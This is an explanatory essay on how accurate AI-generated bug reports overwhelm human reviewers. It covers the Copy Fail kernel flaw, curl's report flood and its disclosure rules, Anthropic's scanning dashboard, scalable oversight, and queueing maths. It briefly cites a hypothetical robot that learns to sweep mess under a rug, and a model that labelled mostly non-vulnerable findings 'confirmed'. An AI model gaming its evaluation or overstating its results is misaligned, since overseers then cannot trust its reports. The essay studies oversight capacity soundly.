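# Overseeing AI systems that produce correct findings faster than people can check and act on them

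## The problem and its terms

AI systems now produce bug reports, code changes, proofs and experimental results faster than the people responsible can check and act on them. Each such output is a *finding*, which a person must check and may have to act on. The people who check findings include software maintainers, patent examiners, journal referees and the research staff of AI companies, and their working hours grow slowly, if at all. For some years the usual complaint about AI output was that too much of it was wrong. In 2026 some software maintainers began to receive large numbers of correct reports, which left them with more work than before.

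Software security is a good place to watch this happen, because individual flaws leave a dated public trail.

### One flaw and the stages it passed through

In March 2026 the security firm Theori reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary user account on an affected machine take full control of it. Theori named the flaw Copy Fail, and it later received the number CVE-2026-31431. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

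*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes how the flaw of the same name was discovered. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, already suspected a weakness in how the kernel's cryptography code handles certain data. The firm put that suspicion into a three-sentence prompt and ran Xint Code, its AI scanning tool, over the whole cryptography subsystem. The scan took about an hour. Copy Fail was the most severe result, and the scan also found other serious flaws.

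The next step is triage, a quick first look to decide which findings get attention and in what order. Theori's report reached the kernel security team on 23 March, and the team acknowledged it the next day. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) describes the team's job as sorting the report, pulling in the developer who knows the code, and getting a fix into the main version of Linux as soon as possible.

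Verification means establishing whether a finding is true and whether it matters. Im's timeline has no separate entry for it, but developers were proposing and reviewing patches on 25 March, so they had evidently accepted the flaw as real within two days of the report. They then had to decide what to do, and chose to remove a 2017 optimisation entirely because they judged that it brought no benefit. Only a person who knew that code could safely make that decision. The action followed on 1 April, nine days after the report, when the fix went into the main version of Linux.

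The fix had not yet reached most users, who get Linux through distributions such as Ubuntu or Red Hat. Each distribution has to adopt a fix and release it. Theori published the flaw on Wednesday 29 April. The Record reported that patches and stopgap measures began reaching users the next day, but some systems stayed unprotected and a workaround circulating online failed on some distributions. The last stage, follow-up, means finding out whether the action worked and who it has not yet reached. Outsiders did much of the follow-up in this case. According to SecurityWeek, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were using the flaw and urged federal agencies to patch within two weeks.

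The kernel team took no part in that. Greg KH wrote that the team's role ends once the fix lands. On 4 May another member of a security mailing list asked whether the reporters had told the team how severe the flaw was. Greg KH replied that he did not remember, because the report, by then six weeks old, was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

### Who does the work, and what has become cheap

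The work in this case is divided in the usual way. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a reference description of how the industry handles flaws, assigns discovery to a finder and reporting to a reporter, who are often the same person. The vendor (whoever maintains the software) validates the report, sets its priority and prepares the patch, sometimes with help from a coordinator. Only the deployers, who run the software, can install the fix. A tool that speeds up discovery therefore saves the finder time but creates more work for the vendor, any coordinator and the deployers.

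AI systems can now produce findings very quickly. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and after twenty minutes it reported one. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, one after another, and filed it with Mozilla, which makes Firefox. By the time they had finished, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, without validation, and received 112 reports.

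Some of the later work is getting easier too. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the open-source developer Stanley (2026) complained of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, but also noted that maintainers were using such tools to develop fixes and write advisories. Verification is quicker when the finder attaches a *reproducer*, a script or input that triggers the flaw on the reviewer's machine. Claude also drafted a patch for that first Firefox flaw. But someone still has to accept a drafted patch, and Anthropic advises maintainers to scrutinize AI-written patches as they would any other outside patch.

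Findings still need judgement from people who know the system, followed by testing and release work, and all of this takes a lot of effort. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a project that was about as automated as any at the time, yet more than 100 people contributed code to it.

### False, true and too difficult

A maintainer who cannot keep up may be suffering from any of three troubles, and they call for different remedies.

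One problem is a flood of false findings. Until early 2026, by Mozilla's account, open-source projects knew AI-written security reports mainly as "unwanted slop". Anyone could cheaply prompt a model to find a "problem" in some code, and a maintainer then had to spend time working out that the problem did not exist. Mozilla's own experiments with older models such as GPT-4, which read through risky code, produced too many false alarms to be usable at scale. Better accuracy solves this problem. Mozilla's later system had the model build and run a test case for each suspected bug, and discarded those it could not reproduce.

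A flood of true findings is another matter. Through 2025 Mozilla shipped fixes for some 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month. In February and March 2026 the figure was 60 to 70, and in April it was 423. Most of the April bugs came from Mozilla's own scanning, so it could in principle have slowed the scanner down, an option that a project on the receiving end of other people's scanners does not have. Even the 112 reports from Anthropic, earlier in the year, had been what a Mozilla engineer described to Axios as "a large influx". The organisation mobilised several engineering teams as if for a security incident, and Mozilla is rich in staff by the standards of open-source software. (Anthropic's later disclosures and the experience of the small project curl show the same pressure on maintainers with far less help.)

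The third problem is that a finding may be too difficult for the people who must judge it. This can happen with a single finding, such as a long proof in a field that no available referee has mastered, or an experimental result that depends on reasoning nobody on the team can follow. More time would be enough for a team that has too many true bug reports to handle, but it helps much less when a referee lacks the knowledge to tell a good proof from a bad one.

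These problems overlap in practice because false and true reports look alike when they arrive, and telling them apart is part of the workload. Reviewers also have to decide whether a true finding matters, which can take more work than confirming that it is true. Mozilla mostly avoids this work. It rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause and assumes that the bad kinds are exploitable, generally without building a working attack to check. It uses the time saved to find and fix more bugs.

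### Why accuracy does not empty the queue

Better models will not necessarily remove the whole difficulty. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, explains why by splitting the reviewer's work on each item into triage, judgment and response. Naito uses "triage" in a narrower sense, to mean working out what kind of statement an output is and so what standard to hold it to. Judgment may take less work as outputs improve. Response, meaning whatever an institution has to do once it has judged, does not, because it grows with the number of outputs that people accept. Naito writes mainly about patent offices, courts and peer review, and excludes fields where a machine can check correctness, which would exclude many software bugs. The point about response still applies to software, and one of Naito's examples of response is writing a software patch.

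Some invented numbers make the effect plain. Let *N* reports arrive each week, let each take *c* hours to check, let a share *p* of them be true, and let each true one take *r* hours to fix, test and release. The week's work is then

hours = *N* × (*c* + *p* × *r*).

Suppose a team receives 100 reports and needs half an hour to check each one and six hours to deal with each true one. If 10% are true, the team spends 50 hours checking and 60 hours fixing, or 110 hours in all. If 90% are true, the total rises to 590 hours. Even if the reports were so reliable that nobody needed to check them, the team would still have 540 hours of fixing to do, nearly five times its total workload when 10% were true.

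The extra work is useful because each of those fixes removes a real flaw. For the same reason, a backlog (findings that have arrived and that nobody has yet dealt with) is a bigger problem when the findings are true. A maintainer can delete false reports and lose nothing, but ignoring true ones leaves real flaws in place, and an attacker with a similar scanner may find them.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee fewer mistakes. If a model produces 100 outputs a week and 10% are wrong, reviewers receive ten errors. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time but people use it to produce 2,000 outputs a week, reviewers receive twenty. Naito adds that people check less carefully when errors are rare, so they miss a larger share of them. A wrong output that passes review is an *escaped error*, and the human work it creates later is *rework*. Rework often falls to the same people who were too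 busy to catch the error.

How bad the problem gets depends on *review capacity*, the hours of qualified human attention available for review per day or week. *Utilisation* is the hours of review work arriving in that period divided by review capacity. When utilisation is 1 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

### Two meanings of scalable oversight

AI safety researchers call this general area *scalable oversight*. It covers methods for supervising AI systems when human attention is scarce or the work exceeds human expertise. These two problems entered the literature separately.

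*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to train AI systems when people have limited time to evaluate them. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers and set aside stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would help it tell which is which, but it cannot keep asking. The people in the office could judge the robot's work well if they had a few hours to inspect it, but they don't have that long for every training example. The designers therefore rely on signs that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot trained on visible dirt may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. The task is to make the most of a "limited oversight budget", for instance by combining a few careful evaluations with many rough ones. Although the paper is about training AI systems rather than reviewing finished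 work, a maintainer with 112 bug reports faces the same shortage of time for careful evaluation.

Six years later, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may "outperform us" at most of the skills a task calls for. Under this definition, a supervisor with unlimited time may still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. To study the problem before such systems existed, they adopted a design called sandwiching, in which people who lack some expertise try to get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do, and experts evaluate the result only at the end.

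In one of their two tests, Bowman and colleagues used reading questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer such questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, so they made the task hard by allowing only five. Working without the model, four of the five participants averaged 49%, while the fifth scored 89%. The sample is tiny, and the experimenters left the fifth participant out of their results because the score was too high. Still, taking away most of the reading time was enough to produce a supervisor who could not judge the work, and an overloaded review queue does the same to its reviewers.

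Later writers often treat the two meanings as one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both cite the 2016 paper for the problem of systems that may be more capable than their evaluators, which is the 2022 definition. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps the meanings separate, listing the high cost of frequent human evaluation apart from the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

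The distinction matters because the two problems need not arrive together. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In most software projects, new code enters review as *pull requests*, proposed changes that someone should look at before they are merged. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who admits to barely looking at raw code anymore, though the researcher could presumably read it given the time. Their case is persuasive for code, but the order may well differ in other fields. In mathematics, a single proof can be too hard for experts to understand when it first appears. They know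 of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Naito's paper comes close, although its remedy is to reduce the volume.

### Four answers

There are four broad proposals for handling the overload. The first is to set an *inflow limit*, a cap or price on submissions that keeps the volume entering review within what people can handle. The second is to rank the findings, so that people check the most important ones first and the rest wait, get a spot check or go unread. The third is to make findings easier to check by requiring submitters to attach evidence, such as a reproducer or a machine-checkable proof, that quickly settles whether a finding is true. The fourth is to hand much of the checking to *AI reviewers*, systems that check the output of other AI systems or of people using methods such as debate and critique, while humans supervise the AI reviewers.

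## How software maintainers were flooded with accurate bug reports

The fullest public record of people being overloaded by accurate findings comes from curl, an open-source program and code library that moves data across networks. It runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, and its developers estimate it has about thirty billion installations. No company owns the project. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and writes about it most weeks, so outsiders can follow the reports as they come in and see each new way the project tries to handle them.

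### From invented flaws to real ones

curl used to pay people who reported security flaws, from $500 for a minor one up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thinks the money drew in many of the false AI-written reports. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) covered a talk in which Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once turned out to be a real security flaw. By the time of the talk, in February 2026, it was more like one in 20 or 30.

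A report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included supporting debugger output. The function it described did not exist and the debugger session was fake, but Stenberg spent "far too much time" on it. The team asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters did little good, since anyone could open a new account the next day.

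At the end of January 2026, the curl project stopped paying for bug reports and moved them from HackerOne, a platform for handling reports in private, to GitHub, where curl keeps its code. GitHub's tools for private reports proved inadequate, and the team moved back on 1 March. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg noted that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" in between, though he could not tell whether this was because the payments had stopped or because reports had to go to an unfamiliar place.

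The reports resumed in March, without most of the earlier nonsense. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, at or slightly above the 2024 level. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May, when he wrote *The pressure* (2026), the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024.

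The work grew faster than the number of reports. In September 2025, three or four reports a week were arriving, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). If one in 25 was real, the team had a new flaw to deal with about every seven weeks. At seven reports a week, with 15% of them real, it had one every week. The reports had doubled, but the flaws needing action had risen about sevenfold. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months, but the actual count in May was even higher, with twelve confirmed flaws waiting and about half of the release cycle left.

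Curl confirmed only 15% of the reports as vulnerabilities, but many others described real defects that had no bearing on security. Curl files these as "just a bug", and in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg puts their average share in 2026 at about 43%. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, that means nearly six in ten reports identified something wrong in the code. Some of the rest describe behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls the reports "typically accurate and correct", and adds that AI tools, like human reporters, remain bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

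Stenberg wrote that post because people kept advising him to ignore anything an AI had helped to write. By October that would have meant ignoring every report, since all the hundreds from the preceding months had involved AI. It would also have meant missing the worst flaw found in curl in years. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner, reported a memory error that a malicious server could exploit when someone uploaded a file to it. In the worst case the server could run its own code on that person's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and, as Stenberg (2026) recounts, rated it HIGH, the second most serious of curl's four levels. It was curl's first HIGH flaw since October 2023. The team brought the next release forward by two weeks.

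### What a sound report costs

A false report can be closed once somebody notices that the function it describes does not exist. If the report is accurate, the team has to confirm and fix the bug, work out when it entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the reporter, as Stenberg explains in *The pressure*.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides of an October talk, he puts the time at "hours to days per issue" and says that better reports take longer. The range is no narrower than the one he gave a year earlier, and he has published no log of hours, so nobody can calculate curl's workload exactly. He adds that once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. If so, most of the time per report goes into understanding and assessing it.

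That decision has become harder because AI tools put together odd sequences of options and calls that make curl misbehave, and a maintainer must then judge whether any real program would ever use curl that way. The tools usually supply reproducers, but these do not show whether one would. Reports are also repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. Stenberg would like each report to open with a paragraph by a human who can explain the problem in a few sentences.

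Confirmed flaws also create release work. The 14 October release of curl fixed a record 24 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg also adapted the fixes for three older versions that paying customers use. In his weekly letter of 16 October, he counted 55 separate patches for those versions.

The person running a scanner does almost none of this work. In the October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on a first look at each finding, that would cost $128,000, not including fixes.

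Part of the work is handling duplicates, because many people run similar tools on the same code and send the team detailed, well-written reports of flaws it already knows about. Fixes also lead to more reports. When curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers feed the fixes to their models and look for similar mistakes nearby.

Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and in May he wrote that he was working more than ever. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates. He described the growing list of unexamined reports as a mental burden, because any of them might be serious. In September he spent a week assessing everything in the inbox and writing thirteen advisories. "Then the next wave hit", he wrote in his letter of 13 September, and by the weekend half a dozen new reports were waiting. Daniel Gustafsson, a member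 of the security team, stepped down in October, though Stenberg did not tie the departure to the reports.

In late May the project guessed that it might publish 55 CVEs in 2026. Stenberg reported that it had published 45 by 18 September. The October release brought the total to 69, and Stenberg's letter of 5 December lists another 19 awaiting the release due on 9 December.

### The pause and the rule of 26 October

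curl's first response to the new flood was to close the door for a while. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. Customers with paid support contracts kept their service, and everyone else had to wait until 3 August. He conceded that attackers would probably not take the month off. The maintainers got their rest, and by Stenberg's letter of 23 August new reports were only trickling in. The lull was brief. After the release of 2 September the team faced what Stenberg called an "extensive queue", most of it from AISLE, a company that sells AI security scanning.

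In mid-October, reports began arriving at a rate of about ten a day. At two hours each, which is low by Stenberg's account, that would be 20 hours of work a day for a handful of people. Stenberg wrote in a letter of 24 October that this onslaught made him decide something had to change. The team also noticed a steep rise in pull requests written partly by AI, and cut the number each contributor could have open at once to two.

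The larger change was that curl stopped keeping minor vulnerabilities secret. Software projects normally keep a reported vulnerability private until they have a fix, so that attackers don't learn of it first. From 26 October, curl asked reporters to file anything of LOW or MEDIUM severity as a public issue on GitHub. Only HIGH and CRITICAL reports stay private. Reporters who are unsure can still use HackerOne, where the team will give its view of the severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that the team could quickly place more than 90% of recent years' submissions below HIGH, so the rule covers most reports.

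Stenberg hoped the rule would spread the work in each report among more people, though he did not expect it to reduce that work. Outsiders can now help judge a report, write the fix and draft the advisory. They can also challenge the team's verdict, and *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites them to do so. Publicity might also improve the fixes, because the researchers who used to examine each fix after a release can now do so beforehand. Linux distributions and other users of curl can see what is coming and prepare for it.

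Somebody might post a severe flaw in public, believing it to be minor. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found. But his experience comes partly from the years of the bounty, when a higher severity rating meant more money. Reporters no longer have that reason to exaggerate, and many now rely on an AI tool's estimate of severity, so past reports may be a weaker guide than he suggests.

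The other risk, which is certain to arise in some form, is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a "slightly longer window" to harm users. He saw no way to avoid this and limited the rule to flaws that are "not terrible". Attackers with the same scanners might find many of these flaws anyway, which would reduce the added harm but not eliminate it.

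The team discussed dismissing every LOW report, which would have been simpler, but the CVE system makes this difficult. A reporter whose flaw gets no CVE can appeal, and Stenberg expects that somebody else would then issue one for any genuine vulnerability. Since curl gained the right to issue its own CVEs, it has been through one such appeal, over a web address that begins with a dot. MITRE, which heard the appeal, asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with curl.

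The team has instead raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg argues that each CVE creates work for security teams around the world, so a CVE for a flaw that could never hurt anyone wastes other people's time too. The change makes recent confirmation rates hard to compare with earlier ones. When Anthropic's scanner delivered 45 findings at once in November, curl confirmed five, or 11%, but it might have confirmed some of the others in the spring.

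The rule's early results are mixed. In the week to 21 November, only eight reports arrived and the team confirmed none of them, but Stenberg had seen lulls before. Newcomers turned up, and he credits the public reports with giving them somewhere to start. He has to review their pull requests, so part of his time has shifted from judging reports to judging other people's fixes. In early December, the scanner produced 25 more findings, which the team put off until after the release.

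### How typical curl is

In April, Stenberg asked other developers whether they were seeing the same thing, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Python, Django, git and Wireshark, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and projects without the problem had little reason to answer, so other projects' own statements are better evidence.

The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in the two years to March 2026, according to an account by Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, reported in Tom's Hardware (2026). Most of the reports were sound, and the increase was more than tenfold, compared with four- or fivefold for curl.

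Duplicate reports do more damage on the Linux list than at curl. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in a message quoted by Slashdot (2026) that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks ago. According to new kernel documentation, several researchers tend to use AI to find the same bug at around the same time, often on the same day. Torvalds asked researchers to read the documentation and send a patch with the report.

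The load then passes to everyone who must keep track of the kernel's published CVEs. A slide by Greg KH, described by Slashdot in *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), shows the number per release rising from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Most are minor, and many are in old or obscure drivers. The kernel project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July, according to a message that Nurpmeso (2026) quoted on a security mailing list. These counts cover only published CVEs, so they don't show how many reports came in or who found the flaws.

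OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, is a more positive example. Its January 2026 release fixed 12 security flaws, all reported by AISLE, the firm that later filled much of curl's September queue. In several cases AISLE also supplied the patch. Tomas Mraz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, praised the "high quality of these reports" in a press release from AISLE. This is evidence that AI findings can be sound and welcome, but it is weak evidence about OpenSSL's workload, because Mraz gave no figure for the total number of reports and a maintainer would be unlikely to complain in the finder's press release.

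### The same flood from the sender's side

Anthropic is one of the largest sources of such findings. It has used Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to scan widely used open-source software, and since May 2026 it has kept a public dashboard showing what happened to the results. The counts below are from Anthropic (2026) as of 2 November and cover findings made over the preceding year. The descriptions draw on Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

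| Stage | Findings | What the count covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before triage |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates examined by outside security firms |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms considered real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings that reached maintainers through this route |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without the outside check, which may include false positives |
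| All reported | 5,087 | The two routes together |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings for which a fix has since appeared |

Anthropic has a backlog of its own. Only about a sixth of the candidates had been through review. Anthropic employs six outside firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write it up, and it says this human step limits how fast it can disclose flaws. Roughly 28,000 candidates had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer. The firms had judged 6,009 valid, but fewer than a third of that number had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

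Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the low number partly to an overloaded system and says some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Of the findings that were reviewed, 94.2% turned out to be valid. That figure does not cover the reports Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, which made up more than 60% of the reports they received. Anthropic also sends the apparently serious candidates for review first, so the rate may not hold for the thousands still awaiting review.

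"Valid" is also defined broadly here. It includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that a maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because they affect code that programs seldom reach. The security firm Anthropic hired decides whether a bug is valid before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic states all this openly and suggests patches as a more reliable but slow measure.

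Maintainers can judge findings much more harshly. In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The model had labelled the findings "confirmed", and no outside firm was involved. The episode therefore does not contradict the 94.2%, but it shows how much a finder and a maintainer can disagree about the same code.

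In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examines the dashboard's figures from late August. He notes that Anthropic's list of individual findings had 202 marked as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. This made him question the true-positive rate, then 91.4%.

The comparison is weaker than it seems. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known, or if editing the details creates a new entry, and neither makes the original finding false. The number fixed is low because fixing takes time. Garrity's criticism of the bookkeeping is stronger. The dashboard's headline figure was 421 patched findings, but the detailed list showed 202. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another, which suggests that it had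 reported the same flaw to some maintainers twice.

Garrity's best evidence is the gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers'. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar gap. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that serious. A maintainer who handled reports in the order of Claude's ratings would spend a good deal of time on minor flaws while worse ones waited.

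## What queueing theory says about overloaded reviewers

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. It applies wherever work arrives at uneven intervals and someone with limited time must handle it, whether that's customers at a checkout or bug reports in a maintainer's inbox. It helps explain how a team like curl's can cope for years and then fall behind within months, and why checking findings faster may not lead to more fixes.

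### Load and capacity

The simplest case is one reviewer who takes findings one at a time, in the order they arrive. The *arrival rate*, written λ, is the number of findings that arrive per hour or week. The *service time* is the human attention that one finding takes, and *S* stands for its average. In these terms utilisation, written ρ, is

ρ = λ × *S* ÷ review capacity.

A reviewer who has 40 hours a week for findings that take two hours each can finish at most 20 a week. If 16 arrive each week, utilisation is 0.8. If 22 arrive, utilisation is 1.1 and the backlog grows by two a week.

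A reviewer with a utilisation of 0.95 has enough time to check every finding, but a backlog still forms because findings arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. Findings have to wait when several arrive together or when one takes three days. If they arrived at regular intervals and all took equally long, there would be almost no backlog.

### Little's law

The size of a backlog and the time that findings spend in it are tied together by a simple rule:

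*L* = λ × *W*,

where *L* is the average number of open findings and *W* is the average time a finding stays open. If seven reports arrive each week and the inbox holds 21 on average, the average report stays open for three weeks.

John Little, an operations researcher, proved the rule in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a shorter proof. If a maintainer starts and ends the year with an empty inbox, counts the open reports every day, and adds up the counts, the total is a number of report-days. Dividing it by the number of days gives *L*, the average number of open reports, and dividing it by the number of reports gives *W*, the average time each one stayed open. So *L* times the number of days equals *W* times the number of reports. Dividing both sides by the number of days gives *L* = λ*W*, where λ is the number of reports per day.

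The result holds whatever order the maintainer works in, and whether or not reports arrive steadily. Little also extends it to periods that begin or end with a backlog, but *W* then counts only the waiting done within the period.

Little's law can be used to check published figures. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. It had started scanning in February and had since told maintainers about an estimated 530 such bugs, or about 35 a week. At that rate, with a two-week average, about 70 should have been open at a typical moment. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530, which left 455 open. The figures could be consistent if Anthropic had sent most of its reports in the last two weeks. More likely, the average covers only the bugs that maintainers had finished patching, which were bound to be the quicker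 ones.

### How long a finding waits

Little's law relates the wait to the backlog but predicts neither. To predict them, queueing theory uses a formula that Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out in the early 1930s. It assumes that findings arrive at random, independently of one another. *The M/G/1 system*, a chapter of lecture notes on production systems, derives the formula in a few steps.

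From here on, *W* means only the wait before the reviewer starts on a finding, and all times are in the reviewer's working hours, so that ρ = λ × *S*. A report that has just arrived may find the reviewer busy with another one. The chance of this is ρ, and *R* stands for the average time left on the job in hand. The new report must also wait for everything already in the queue. By Little's law the queue holds λ*W* reports on average, and each takes *S* hours, so together they add λ*WS* hours, which is the same as ρ*W*. Altogether,

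*W* = ρ*W* + ρ*R*, and so *W* = ρ*R* ÷ (1 − ρ).

When jobs vary in length, *R*, the average time left on the job in progress, is more than half the average job, because a new report is more likely to arrive during a long job than a short one. Suppose half of a reviewer's jobs take one hour and the other half take nine. The average job takes five hours, but the reviewer spends nine-tenths of the working time on the long jobs, so a report that arrives while the reviewer is busy usually arrives during a long one. The average time left is therefore 4.1 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for half the average job.

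How far *R* exceeds half the average depends on how much the jobs vary. The usual measure is the squared coefficient of variation, here called *v*, which is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its average. It is zero when every job takes equally long. With this measure *R* = *S*(1 + *v*) ÷ 2, and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula becomes

*W* = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + *v*) ÷ 2] × *S*.

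The wait is thus a congestion factor, times a variability factor, times the average job. For jobs that average two hours, it comes to the following number of working hours:

| Utilisation | All jobs equal (*v* = 0) | Moderate variation (*v* = 1) | High variation (*v* = 4) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 198 | 495 |

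Raising a reviewer's utilization from 0.90 to 0.95 takes only about 6% more reports, but it more than doubles the wait. At 0.95, the reviewer has one spare hour in twenty to catch up after a bad week. Unused time in quiet weeks doesn't offset this, because nobody can review a report before it arrives.

Variation in how long jobs take lengthens the wait, as a longer average does. When jobs vary a lot (*v* = 4), they wait as long for a reviewer working at half capacity as identical jobs would for a reviewer at 83%. Software maintainers' jobs probably vary a lot, since Stenberg says an issue can take anywhere from hours to days.

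Raising the share of true reports changes both factors. In the invented example from the first section, with 10% of reports true, the average job takes 1.1 hours and *v* is 2.7, because most reports are quick and a few take most of a day. With 90% true, *v* falls to 0.09, but the average job takes 5.9 hours. For a given number of reports, the heavier load easily outweighs the gain in predictability.

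Uneven arrivals lengthen the wait as well. Scanners tend to deliver findings in batches, and *The M/G/1 system* gives the extra delay. For batches of a fixed size *n*, it works out at

(*n* − 1) × *S* ÷ [2(1 − ρ)].

If a reviewer is busy only half the time (a utilisation of 0.5) and jobs average two hours with moderate variation, reports that arrive singly wait two hours on average. If the same number arrive in batches of 45, the number of findings curl received at once in November, the average wait is 90 hours, or more than two working weeks. About half of that wait is for other reports in the same batch, and nearly all the rest is for earlier batches that the reviewer has not finished.

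So a sender can help just by spreading out its reports. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic promises to agree on a "sustainable pace" with maintainers before sending any one project a large number of findings.

### When more arrives than leaves

When utilisation is 1 or more, the waiting-time formula no longer applies because the waiting time has no stable average. The backlog grows each day by the number of arrivals minus the number of departures.

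Anthropic's dashboard lets readers estimate this growth for the flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. The figures for 22 May come from copies of the page preserved in a mailing-list message and on a news site. The figures for 2 November, 164 days later, come from Anthropic.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
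| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The number of reports without a known patch rose by 18 a day, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had sent nothing more after 2 November, maintainers would have needed almost four years to patch the rest at the same rate.

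That projection treats 680 separate projects as one queue, but some may have fixed everything they received while others have fixed nothing. The rates are also inexact. The May figures covered only Mythos Preview, whereas the November figures include other Claude models, so part of the increase may come from wider counting. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November total, which would make the increase look smaller.

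Patches also lag behind reports. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low count in May, when many reports were still new, but by November the lag could no longer explain most of the gap. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, nearly 1,000 of those reports would have had no known patch more than five months later, though some were probably duplicates. Garrity recorded 421 patches on the dashboard's late-August update, which implies about 3.4 a day up to then and 3.1 a day afterwards. If maintainers had only been a few months behind, the rate should have risen by the autumn.

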